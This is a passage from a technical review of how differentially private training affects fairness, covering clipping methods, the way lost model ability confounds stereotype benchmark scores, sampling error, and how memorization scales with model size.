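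The non-private models had the highest compression and the best accuracy. The models with ε = 1 had the second-highest compression, but their accuracy was poor. On the inference task, no setting did substantially better than guessing. Compression was lowest at intermediate privacy levels, around ε = 30 for parts of speech and ε = 8 for inference. But the most private models scored very low on one of three alternative measures of compression.

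XLM-R already scored well on compression before it was fine-tuned on either task, so high compression at ε = 1 may only mean that fine-tuning had changed the model little. At every privacy level, translations also matched best between similar languages and between those most common in pretraining. The experiments therefore give no example of a model that is private, accurate and equally good in all languages, and Rust and Søgaard leave how to train one as an open problem.

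### Settings chosen for private training

A more practical argument for optimism is that earlier experiments used DP-SGD badly. Researchers typically found the best settings for an ordinary model and then added clipping and noise. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) instead tuned the private model separately, including its learning rate, depth and clipping limit.

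They trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets of personal data and compared subgroups defined by race and sex. They measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup AUC.

| Dataset and prediction | No DP | DP, copied settings | DP, tuned settings |
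|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.184 |
| ACS Income | 0.255 | 0.350 | 0.223 |
| ACS Employment | 0.340 | 0.313 | 0.207 |
| LSAC (passing the bar exam) | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.082 |

The tuned private models had a smaller gap than the non-private ones on three of the five datasets. They also had smaller gaps in demographic parity on all five, in equalized odds on four, and in predictive parity (equal precision across groups) on three. Overall AUC fell by no more than about 0.04 and usually by much less. But with copied settings, the private COMPAS model had an AUC of 0.535, barely better than chance.

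Some of the gaps depend on very few people. On Adult, the equalized odds gap of the tuned private model was exactly 0.8 in all ten runs, which suggests that a subgroup with only a handful of high earners determined it. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues kept such small subgroups on purpose because real data contain them, but the resulting figures are not reliable enough for fine comparisons.

Demelius and colleagues tested the claim on their six datasets (four tabular and two image). They used simpler groups, such as men and women, and gave the tuned and untuned private models the same budget. Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets. DP had significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of them. Tuning removed the extra gap on COMPAS, narrowed it on Adult, and made no significant difference on the celebrity photographs or the digits.

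Demelius and colleagues found that tuning improved none of the fairness measures on ACS Employment, where Santana de Oliveira and colleagues had seen some of their clearest gains. But Demelius and colleagues compared different groups, people with and without impaired vision, so a setting that helps one minority may do nothing for another in the same data.

Tuning still made the results more predictable. Settings that worked well without DP sometimes gave a private model with good accuracy and a small gap, and sometimes one with poor accuracy and a large gap. Among the most accurate private models, the gap varied much less. According to Demelius and colleagues, choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would have gained little, because there were almost no models with high accuracy and a smaller gap.

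### What tuning costs in privacy

Each tuning trial trains a model on the private data, and the developer chooses settings based on the results, so even the published settings can reveal information about the data. For instance, one very unusual record might make a low clipping limit perform worse, and an attacker who learned that the developer chose a higher limit would have a hint that the record was in the data. Running many trials also makes rare leaks more likely. If one training run has a 1% chance of producing a model that reveals a certain text, 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one such model, and the developer may pick it.

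The simplest way to account for the privacy loss from a search over settings is to add up the privacy budgets of all the runs. Demelius and colleagues tried 384 private settings on their smaller tables, and 384 runs at ε = 5 give a total ε of 1,920, which is too large to provide a meaningful guarantee. A better method is to draw the number of trials at random and release only the best result. If each trial is private, the total privacy loss can then stay modest.

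Santana de Oliveira and colleagues used a result of this kind. They counted an ε of 20 for cross-validation, because each record was used in four training runs at ε = 5, then added 2 for the search and 5 for the final model. The total is 27, and e²⁷ is more than 500 billion. They describe the search as exhaustive, and if they did not randomize the number of trials, the true total could be higher.

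Copying settings from a non-private model can still leak private information, because the developer chose them using the private data without noise, and the privacy budget doesn't cover that choice. In practice the leak may be small. Demelius and colleagues cite tests in which attackers learned far less from tuning than the formulas allow, and hardly anything under realistic conditions.

### Scaling every gradient alike

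Changing how DP-SGD clips is the other main proposal. Esipova and colleagues designed DPSGD-Global-Adapt to keep the direction of each step close to what it would be without clipping. It works as follows:

1. Set an upper limit Z that is longer than most gradients.
2. Multiply every gradient of length Z or less by the same factor, C/Z. Cut any longer gradient to length C.
3. Add up the results, add noise and move the parameters as in DP-SGD.
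4. Count the gradients that are longer than a chosen multiple of Z, add noise to the count, and adjust Z for the next step.

In the earlier example, 90 common texts have gradients of length 1 and 10 rare texts have gradients of length 4. With C = 1, Z = 4 and σ = 5, each common gradient shrinks to 0.25 and each rare one to 1, so the groups' summed gradients have lengths of 22.5 and 10. The step turns 24 degrees toward the rare group, as it would without clipping. But the noise is still 5 in each direction, so both sums are as small relative to the noise as in ordinary DP-SGD with a clipping limit of 4.

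For a fixed Z, DPSGD-Global-Adapt is identical to ordinary DP-SGD except for a change in the learning rate. Global scaling therefore still requires a choice between a skewed direction and a noisier step. DPSGD-Global-Adapt contributes a way to adjust Z automatically during training without knowing which group an example belongs to. This is useful where the law forbids treating groups differently, or where nobody has recorded the groups.

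Demelius and colleagues compared it with ordinary DP-SGD after tuning both. It significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on the two datasets where tuning alone had failed, the photographs and the digits, but not on the four tabular datasets. It rarely made anything worse, so they consider it a reasonable alternative but not a dependable remedy.

### A floor under the clipping limit

Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* that an adaptive limit can also fall too low, often shrinking almost to zero. As training proceeds, the model fits the majority well and its gradients become short. Because few long gradients remain, the algorithm lowers the limit, which then cuts those gradients, many of them from minorities, to almost nothing.

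They propose a lower bound, C_LB. After each step, the limit becomes

Cₜ₊₁ = max(C_LB, Cₜ · exp(η · (b − γ)))

where b is a noisy estimate of the share of gradients longer than 2.5Cₜ, γ = 0.5 is the target share, and η = 0.2 sets the speed of adjustment. If only 10% of the gradients are that long, the limit falls by about 8% per step. Without a floor, it would be below 2% of its original value after 50 such steps. The count itself costs very little privacy. Its noise is ten times the gradient noise, so the total cost is the same as if the gradient noise were about 0.5% lower.

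A toy problem shows the effect of the collapse. A model must estimate the average of a dataset in which 60% of the values are near 0 and 40% are near 1, so the right answer is 0.4. As the clipping limit shrinks, all clipped gradients become equally short, and each update depends only on how many values lie on each side of the estimate. The estimate then goes to 0, where most of the values are, so the model has in effect learned the median instead of the mean. With a floor on the limit, the estimate stays close to 0.4.

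Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and two tabular datasets. On the digit images with few 8s and on the clothing images, it raised accuracy on the worst-served class by more than 10 points compared with adaptive clipping without a floor, and by 5 points compared with a well-chosen fixed limit. The method helped on the clothing images even though all the classes are the same size and the worst-served ones are just hard to tell apart, as shirts and coats are.

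They also repeated the comparison with the privacy loss from tuning included. The advantage largely held at moderate and high total privacy budgets but was inconsistent at very low ones, where the noise was strong and the budget allowed few tuning trials. The floor is one more setting to tune, though a fixed value of 0.1 came close to the best results throughout.

### Smooth clipping

Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, object to the hard cutoff itself. If two gradients have lengths of 20 and 1,000 and the limit C is below 20, ordinary clipping shortens both to C, although one may carry a stronger signal. Their method multiplies each gradient g by tanh(C/‖g‖), a smooth function that keeps the gradient's length below C, and adapts C during training.

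The arithmetic doesn't bear out this motivation. The table shows what both kinds of clipping do when C = 1.

| Original length | After ordinary clipping | After smooth clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The smooth function still gives gradients of length 20 and 1,000 almost exactly the same length. It separates only gradients near the limit, and it never leaves a gradient longer than ordinary clipping would. In the example of common and rare texts, it lowers the common pull from 90 to about 69 and the rare pull from 10 to 9.8. The step turns 8 degrees toward the rare group instead of 6, but the rare group's signal is no clearer against the noise.

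This fits what Soleymani and colleagues found when they used smoothing with a fixed clipping limit. It narrowed the gap in loss between groups in 6 of 13 comparisons and widened it in 7. They conclude that adapting the limit is essential, but adaptive clipping without smoothing also didn't differ significantly from DP-SGD. Only combining the two did significantly better, and the reason is unclear.

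The largest reported reduction in the gap, 87%, comes from an income table with C = 0.01. At that limit the DP-SGD model had an F1 score of 0.01, so it had practically failed to learn the task. Soleymani and colleagues also report a smaller loss gap between men and women than the earlier work on DPSGD-Global-Adapt (0.168 against 0.21), but their loss was higher for both women (0.364 against 0.18) and men (0.532 against 0.39).

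### The test on clinical notes

Soleymani and colleagues also tested their method on text, using discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The model had to predict which of four ranges a patient's length of stay fell into. They used ClinicalBERT, a language model pretrained on medical text, and trained only the final classification layer, with ε = 8.

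Accuracy was 87.2% without DP. The table gives the results of the private methods, averaged over five runs. For each pair of groups, the first figure is the average size of the loss gap in a run, whichever group did worse. The second is the gap between the groups' average losses, which cancels differences that change direction from run to run. (The losses are totals over batches of text, so only the comparison between methods is meaningful.)

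| | DP-SGD | Adaptive clipping | SoftAdaClip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 74.2% | 73.6% |
| Men and women | 48.7 / 10.0 | 34.5 / 34.5 | 29.2 / 9.1 |
| Younger and older patients | 31.9 / 25.8 | 28.5 / 24.5 | 33.9 / 33.9 |
| White and non-White patients | 33.6 / 7.5 | 34.7 / 20.6 | 22.4 / 16.3 |

By the first figure, which Soleymani and colleagues use, SoftAdaClip reduced the average gap by 25% compared with DP-SGD, although the age gap grew slightly. But total loss fell by 31%, so the gap didn't shrink relative to the loss.

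Under DP-SGD, the sex gap averaged 48.7 within individual runs, but the gap between men's and women's averages across runs was only 10.0, so men did worse in some runs and women in others. Much of SoftAdaClip's improvement came from reducing this instability. The gap between the averages grew for age and ethnicity, and its mean over the three pairs rose from about 14 to 20. An unpredictable gap still matters to patients because a hospital deploys a single model, but it is a different problem from a method that reliably disadvantages the same group.

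### From tables and images to text

Only two of these experiments, those with XLM-R and ClinicalBERT, used language models, and both models classified text rather than generating it. In the ClinicalBERT experiment, clipping and noise affected only one layer on top of fixed representations. The other tests of tuning and clipping used small networks or even simpler models, on tables and images. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes another encouraging result, also with images, in which privately fine-tuned classifiers were nearly as accurate as non-private ones and showed no larger gaps between demographic groups.

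The case for tuning probably also applies to fine-tuning a small language model, where a developer can run many trials. It is much harder to apply to private pretraining, because nobody is likely to repeat a run the size of VaultGemma's for hundreds of settings.

None of these experiments measured stereotyping, but the clipping limit could affect that too. In the earlier nurse example, a limit of 0.1 turned a 90% association into 99%. An adaptive limit that shrank toward zero would push the association toward 100%, while a floor of 0.5 on the limit would keep it at 94% or less. Repeating the DistilGPT2 experiment with such a floor would test whether clipping strengthens stereotypes in a language model.

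## Whether bias scores measure fairness or lost ability

A model's bias score can improve because the model became fairer or because it became worse at language. Private training makes models worse at language, so VaultGemma's low stereotype scores don't show that DP weakens stereotypes unless lost ability is ruled out as the cause.

### How guessing lowers a stereotype score

Under Tenorio and colleagues' scoring, a model that ranks StereoSet's options at random has an SS of 50 and an LMS of about 67, so its ICAT is also about 67. Gemma 2 2B's ICAT on the fill-in part was slightly lower, at 65.0.

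The bias score in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) has the same problem. It combines the two scores into one that runs from 0 (best) to 1. Random guessing scores 0.33, the same as a perfectly fluent model that prefers the stereotype two-thirds of the time.

A simple mixture shows what happens between these extremes. Suppose a model has learned a share p of the items and guesses on the rest. On the learned items, it always ranks a meaningful option first and prefers the stereotype s percent of the time. Then

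LMS = 100p + 66.7 · (1 − p)

SS = 50 + (s − 50) · 100p / LMS

Tenorio and colleagues compute SS only from items on which a meaningful option came first, which is why the formula divides by LMS. With s = 65, a model that has learned every item has an SS of 65. A model that has learned half of them has an LMS of 83 and an SS of 59, although its preference on the items it has learned is equally strong.

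Gemma 3 1B's scores determine its p and s. We can keep s fixed and lower p to match VaultGemma's LMS. The formulas then give a prediction of the SS that VaultGemma would have if it differed from Gemma 3 1B only in ability.

| StereoSet part | p, Gemma 3 1B | p, VaultGemma | SS, Gemma 3 1B | SS predicted for VaultGemma | SS observed for VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a word | 0.915 | 0.909 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 62.6 |
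| Choosing the next sentence | 0.654 | 0.606 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 52.0 |

Lost ability, as LMS measures it, explains almost none of the difference on the first part and about a tenth of it on the second.

But LMS is a very easy test. Knowing that girls are not "more fish than boys" takes much less skill than knowing what people say about girls. Nadeem and colleagues found that LMS and SS rise together across models. In their figures for three versions of GPT-2 trained on the same text, LMS on the fill-in part rose only from 91.0 for the smallest to 91.8 for the largest, while SS rose from 60.4 to 63.9. The mixture, adjusted for their scoring, predicts that SS would rise by 0.2 points, but it rose by 3.5. So a model's general ability can affect its SS substantially while its LMS barely changes.

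The result for VaultGemma is different when ability is measured with a harder test, SocialIQA, which asks three-choice questions about social situations. VaultGemma's lead over guessing on this test was about 81% of Gemma 3 1B's. If its preference for stereotypes shrank in the same proportion, its SS on the fill-in part would be 61.6, slightly below the 62.6 observed. The same adjustment would explain about a third of the difference on the next-sentence part, half of it on CrowS-Pairs and a fifth on WinoBias type 1. Neither SocialIQA nor LMS has been established as the right measure for this adjustment.

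Fine-tuning results fit the lost-ability explanation less easily. The private versions of DistilGPT2 predicted text worse than the ordinary one, but Srivastava and colleagues found that they showed slightly more stereotyping on StereoSet for gender, race and religion. If the private models had guessed more, their scores should have been closer to 50. They may instead have kept more of the stereotypes they started with.

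### Sampling error

Some of VaultGemma's advantage could also be an accident of which items the tests contain. For two models with stereotype scores SS₁ and SS₂ on n items each, the standard error of the difference is

√[ (SS₁ · (100 − SS₁) + SS₂ · (100 − SS₂)) / n ]

if the two sets of answers are independent. The table applies this to Gemma 3 1B and VaultGemma.

| Test | Items | Gemma 3 1B minus VaultGemma | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
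|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 2,106 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 2,123 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| WinoBias type 1 | 396 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| WinoBias type 2 | 396 | −0.3 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Neither StereoSet result is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a difference of about two standard errors. With five tests, a cautious analyst would raise that threshold to about 2.6, and only CrowS-Pairs would meet it.

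The two models' answers are not independent, because both models were tested on the same items. A paired test would be better. It counts only the items on which the models disagree and checks whether one model chose the stereotype more often. On CrowS-Pairs, Gemma 3 1B preferred the stereotype on about 74 more pairs than VaultGemma did. If the models disagreed on 20% of the pairs, that difference would be more than four standard errors. On the fill-in part of StereoSet, the difference is about 37 items, which would be significant if the models disagreed on fewer than about 350. Tenorio and colleagues report only totals, so readers can't run this test.

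Other sources of error work in the opposite direction. StereoSet's public part, which has the same number of items as the table, covers only about 80 group terms, with about 26 fill-in items each. A quirk in how a model treats the word "grandfather" can affect many of that term's items at once, which makes the true error larger than the formula gives. Each model also comes from a single training run, so even a significant difference might reflect chance in training rather than DP.

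Bias scores also vary with the wording of the question. *BiAxisBias* (2026) put the same question to eight models in five equivalent wordings, and each model's bias score varied by between 5 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Rewording the prompt changed more answers than repeating it did. With three tries each, 10.5% of answers changed at least once under different wordings, compared with 6.3% under identical prompts. A paired analysis put the difference at 4.25 points, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 7.47. The ranking of the models was fairly stable, although those in the middle changed places. StereoSet's scoring asks no question, so these numbers don't transfer directly, but a 2-point difference on a single set of sentences is small.

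### Toxicity classifiers and the collapse of recall

Classification has the same problem, most clearly in the work of Islam and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments, training only its last three parts (7.6 million of 109 million parameters). They used two datasets. Jigsaw Unintended Bias supplied about 216,000 training comments, and the other, from the University of California, Berkeley, had 38,564 social media comments, 70% of which were used for training. They trained each model without DP and at ε = 0.5, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and averaged the results over three runs.

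They compared comments that mention men, women, transgender people, White people, Black people or Asian people with the remaining comments. The groups are therefore defined by whom a comment mentions, not by who wrote it.

| | Jigsaw, no DP | Jigsaw, ε = 0.5 | Berkeley, no DP | Berkeley, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.1% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| Recall (toxic comments caught) | 80.9% | 64.2% | 62.3% | 37.1% |
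| False positive rate | 8.0% | 11.1% | 12.0% | 6.9% |
| AUC | 0.946 | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.790 |

On the Berkeley data, recall had already fallen to 46.9% at ε = 9. (Islam and colleagues write that the false positive rate rose on that dataset, but their own figures show a fall.)

Equalized odds still improved. On the scale Islam and colleagues use, where 1 means no difference between a group and everyone else, the score for comments about transgender people on Jigsaw rose from 0.818 at ε = 9 to 0.952 at ε = 0.5. For comments about men on the Berkeley data, it rose from 0.955 without DP to 0.983 with it. The researchers attribute the improvement to the loss of recall. If a classifier catches 80% of the abuse aimed at one group and 60% of the abuse aimed at another, the gap is 20 points. If it then catches half as much of both, the gap shrinks to 10 points, even though the classifier misses more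 of the abuse aimed at each group.

Demographic parity improved on the Berkeley data because the private model flagged fewer comments overall, and got worse on Jigsaw because it flagged more.

Islam and colleagues therefore rely on AUC, which doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold for flagging a comment. They use three versions:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments about the same group.
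- **BPSN** compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments about anyone else. A low value means that the model tends to treat the mere mention of the group as toxic.
- **BNSP** compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments about anyone else. A low value means that the model tends to miss abuse of the group.

For all six groups, all three were 0.008 to 0.109 lower at ε = 0.5 than without DP. Islam and colleagues conclude that DP made the model 4–11% more biased against several groups.

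That conclusion has the opposite flaw to the one they found in equalized odds, because a model that gets worse for everyone also has a lower AUC for every group. On both datasets, subgroup AUC fell by an average of 0.057 across the six groups, which is less than the drop in overall AUC (0.074 on Jigsaw and 0.065 on the Berkeley data).

The gaps between groups are better evidence of a disparity. Islam and colleagues compared three pairs of gender groups and three pairs of racial groups on each measure. Of the resulting 36 gaps, 21 were wider at ε = 0.5 than without DP and 15 were narrower. On Jigsaw, the gap in subgroup AUC between comments about Black people and comments about Asian people grew from 0.077 to 0.142, while the gap between comments about men and comments about transgender people shrank from 0.098 to 0.010. Some of these figures depend on very few comments, since the Jigsaw test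 set has only 21 toxic comments about Asian people and 26 about transgender people. The experiment is strong evidence that private training reduced performance, but weak evidence that it did so more for some groups than for others.

### Models that are neutral because they can't answer

Small models can have this problem even without private training. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 5 billion parameters on BBQ, a multiple-choice test about stereotypes. Nearly all the bias scores were within 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100. But the Qwen2.5 models, whose scores were the most consistently close to zero, had an F1 score of only about 16% on stories that leave the answer open. A model that always chose the same letter would get about the same F1 score, if F1 is averaged over the three answer letters. Manduru and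 Domeniconi call this combination of near-zero bias scores and poor performance vacuous neutrality.

One result shows that BBQ's bias score can miss extreme behavior. In stories about disability, Qwen2.5-3B named the person from the stereotyped group about 154 times as often as the other person. BBQ asks both negative questions (who was the problem?) and non-negative ones. Always naming the same person counts as biased on the negative questions and as biased in the opposite direction on the non-negative ones, so the two cancel out in the score.

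A model can have low bias scores and still answer well, as Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini did. Phi-3.5-mini had an F1 score above 90% on the open stories. BBQ can distinguish these models from Qwen2.5 because its questions have right answers. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have no right answers, so Manduru and Domeniconi consider them insufficient on their own for deciding whether to deploy a model. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) defends StereoSet on the ground that its unrelated option separates coherence from stereotyping. That option does expose models that write nonsense, but every model in the VaultGemma comparison scored near 97 on the fill-in part, so it can't detect subtler losses.

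Bias scores are hard to correct for ability because the relationship between the two depends on the task. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested how fairly models judge court cases, reports that bias rose substantially with accuracy. In contrast, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found less bias in the more capable of two Llama 3 models. They asked the models whom the pronouns in WinoBias refer to. Ability helped the models avoid stereotypes mainly where grammar determines the answer. There, the bias in the models' probabilities fell from 27.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 5.6% for the 70-billion one. Where grammar doesn't determine the answer, the bias fell only from 46.0% to 38.4%.

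### What the test sentences contain

The test sentences are another weakness. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked a random sample of 100 tests from each of several benchmark parts for problems with what the tests measure and how they measure it. The table gives the share of tests in which they found no problems.

| Benchmark | Tests without problems |
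|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 6% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% |
| WinoBias type 1 | 22% |
| WinoBias type 2 | 38% |

Typing errors and clumsy grammar account for few of the failures, since only 7% to 10% of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs tests pass even when those errors are ignored. The paper's title refers to a StereoSet item about race that follows a sentence about liking "Norweigan salmon" with one about an exchange student. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American one.

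Errors like these mostly add noise, which pulls scores toward 50. Other items give more capable models a worse score. One CrowS-Pairs item reads "Vince was poor so he had very little money", and the alternative replaces "poor" with "rich". Any competent reader prefers the first version, which counts as the stereotype. One StereoSet continuation correctly states that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. Nadeem and colleagues themselves mention an item in which a chef's food is either "delicious" (the stereotype) or "disgusting". If private training makes a model worse at logic and general knowledge, its stereotype score will improve on such items without any change in prejudice.

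*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowdworkers confirmed 80% of a sample of its items, compared with 62% for StereoSet. But crowdworkers can agree that a sentence expresses a stereotype even when the sentence paired with it is a poor comparison. Researchers still use both benchmarks despite the criticism. *RobustDebias* (2026) acknowledges the noise in CrowS-Pairs but keeps the benchmark because it is widely used.

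*Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) tested replacing bias scores based on sentence probabilities with scores based on entailment, meaning whether a model judges that one sentence follows from another. The entailment scores did not track the probability scores. After debiasing on news text, BERT Large Cased improved from 70.7 to 58.5 by probability but worsened from 63.2 to 79.5 by entailment. The entailment scores were also inconsistent with each other, and only 5 of 28 pairs were even moderately related (R² above 0.5).

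### From sentence probabilities to generated text

A low stereotype score matters to users only if it carries over to the text the model writes. In the VaultGemma study, it did not do so reliably.

Sivakumar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They measured how much more often a model links each of 40 occupations to "he" than to "she", first from its probabilities and then from its answers to prompts. The two measures had a correlation of at least 0.94 in each of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The correlation was at least 0.96 in two base models without instruction tuning, which makes the result more relevant to VaultGemma. On BBQ, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but only 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

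*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared seven instruction-tuned models on three artificial tests and three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. All six measured bias about gender and occupation. The artificial tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased on the realistic tasks. The realistic tasks also agreed poorly with one another.

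These findings are compatible because Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within each model, while Lum and colleagues compared models with one another. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the occupations to which a model assigns the highest male probability are also the most male in its answers. Someone choosing between a private model and an ordinary one needs a comparison across models, and these within-model figures offer only limited reassurance about that.

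| Model | Bias in probabilities | Bias in answers, with a few examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |

The least biased model is the same in both columns, but the model with the most biased probabilities has the second least biased answers. A large difference in probabilities seems to carry over to answers, but a difference of a few points may not. Seven models, or four, are too few to settle how strong the relationship is. Still, the StereoSet differences between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B are small enough that one shouldn't expect them to carry over.

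### Comparing twins at equal loss

An experiment could separate fairness from lost ability by comparing a private model with an ordinary one that predicts text equally well. It would go as follows:

1. Train a small model with DP-SGD and measure its loss on text that neither model will train on.
2. Train a twin with the same architecture, data, batch size and starting parameters but without clipping or noise, and save copies of it along the way.
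3. Choose the saved copy whose loss on the same text equals the private model's final loss.
4. Give both models the same bias tests and compare them item by item.
5. Repeat all of this with several random seeds.

If the private model and the ordinary model with equal loss have the same stereotype score, and the fully trained ordinary model has a higher one, lost ability explains the private model's lower score. If the private model scores lower than the ordinary model with equal loss, DP weakens stereotypes more than lost ability alone would. If it scores higher, DP strengthens stereotypes, as Srivastava and colleagues claim.

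Comparing the private model only with an ordinary model stopped early could hide an effect of DP, because the ordinary model, much like the private one, may have learned common patterns but not yet rare ones. Adding a second comparison model that reaches the same loss because it is smaller or trained on less text would guard against that. The researchers should also report loss separately for text about or by different groups, since two models with the same average loss can make their errors on different groups' text. Testing versions with only clipping or only noise would show which of the two is responsible for any effect of DP.

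The tests would have to include generated text and record how strongly each model prefers the stereotype, as well as how often. If twins disagreed on 20% of the fill-in items in StereoSet, the standard error for one pair would be about 1 point, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more. Detecting smaller differences would require more items and more pairs of twins.

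A second training run at VaultGemma's scale would take a great deal of compute, but the comparison needs much less with fine-tuning. Copies of DistilGPT2 saved during its ordinary run would probably have included one with the same perplexity as each private model, and saving them would have taken almost no extra compute.

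## Whether small size makes the conflict worse

A small model has less capacity to learn rare patterns than a large one, and less general knowledge to rely on when clipping and noise limit what it learns from private text. Both are reasons to expect larger performance disparities. But small models also memorize less, so they leak less training data even without DP, and in some tests they show less stereotyping.

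### How memorization grows with size

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-Neo models could exactly complete passages from their training data, the Pile. The four models ranged from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. On a sample chosen to include many heavily repeated passages, a tenfold increase in size raised the share completed exactly by 19 percentage points. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed about 40% of the passages. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other text, completed only about 6%, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memory.

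Size mattered less in a random sample. Given 950 tokens of context, the smallest GPT-Neo model completed 4% of passages and the largest 7%, while GPT-2 XL completed 2%. If any good model could complete that 2% without having memorized it, the largest GPT-Neo model memorized about 2.5 times as much as the smallest, with 48 times as many parameters.

Repetition and the choice of training data can affect memorization more than model size does. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely memorized text that appeared only once, and that the share they memorized rose steadily with the number of copies. They also tested the OPT family of models, whose deduplicated training data only partly overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did.

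In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted biographies, book passages and test questions up to 256 times each. With the same number of copies, the larger model memorized more on every task, and its memorization became measurable after fewer copies. Increasing the training text from 100 to 500 billion tokens weakened memorization of the inserted texts.

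More recent measurements also show that larger models memorize more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families. In the OLMo 2 family, the number of test sequences a model reproduced rose from about 39,000 at 1 billion parameters to 96,000 at 32 billion. But memorization rates differed between families by a factor of up to 100, largely because of their training data.

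Larger models also memorized rarer text and a larger share of ordinary prose. In the OpenLLaMA family, ordinary prose made up 22% of the memorized sequences at 3 billion parameters and 28% at 13 billion, and the rest was code and formulaic documents. Since private messages are mostly ordinary prose, small size may protect them somewhat better than the overall rates suggest.

Some of the apparent growth in memorization with model size comes from better prediction. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that true memorization generally makes up a smaller share of exact completions as models grow. For names four tokens long, up to 90% of the completions that looked memorized failed the paper's stricter test for memorization. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that exact copies were too rare in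 a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a stable comparison with a 3-billion-parameter one.

A small model with a low extraction rate can still reveal that a text was in its training data, so a developer who needs a formal bound on this leakage needs differential privacy (DP) at any model size.

### Storage and rare patterns

The limited capacity that keeps a small model from memorizing private text may also keep it from learning how a small group writes. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied this limit with 100,000 random 100-bit strings. Because the strings are random, a model can predict them only by memorizing them. In training, the most common string appeared twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on.

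The models memorized the strings roughly from most to least common, and their capacity grew in proportion to their size, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 1 million parameters stores only about the 10,000 most common strings, while one with 5 million stores about the 50,000 most common.

Larger models also needed fewer presentations of each string. Every model memorized faster with practice, but small models stopped improving sooner. While the 12-layer models were still improving, a string that was ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many presentations. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings partway through training, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new ones after a single presentation.

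Random strings are an extreme case. A minority dialect shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with the majority dialect, so a model needs far less storage to learn it. Differential privacy also removes part of the large model's advantage, because it is designed to prevent learning from a single example. Private training could therefore narrow the gap between large and small models on the rarest patterns by making the large models worse.

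### Size and bias without private training

In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT at four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters. They trained every model without DP for 8,000 steps on Wikipedia, web pages from Common Crawl, or both.

For gender, they measured how much naming an occupation changes the probability of each pronoun:

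bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the pronoun's probability in a sentence such as "___ is a nurse", and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. If "nurse" raises the probability of "she" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of "he" from 0.6 to 0.3, the bias is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39.

They also had the models complete sentences about roughly 50 identity groups and scored the completions for negative sentiment. Finally, they fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and compared how often each model wrongly flagged harmless sentences about different groups. The table shows the results by model size.

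| Pretraining text | Gender bias for occupations | Negative completions | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Rose slightly | Rose | Fell, with smaller differences between groups |
| Common Crawl | Fell | Rose | Fell, with smaller differences between groups |
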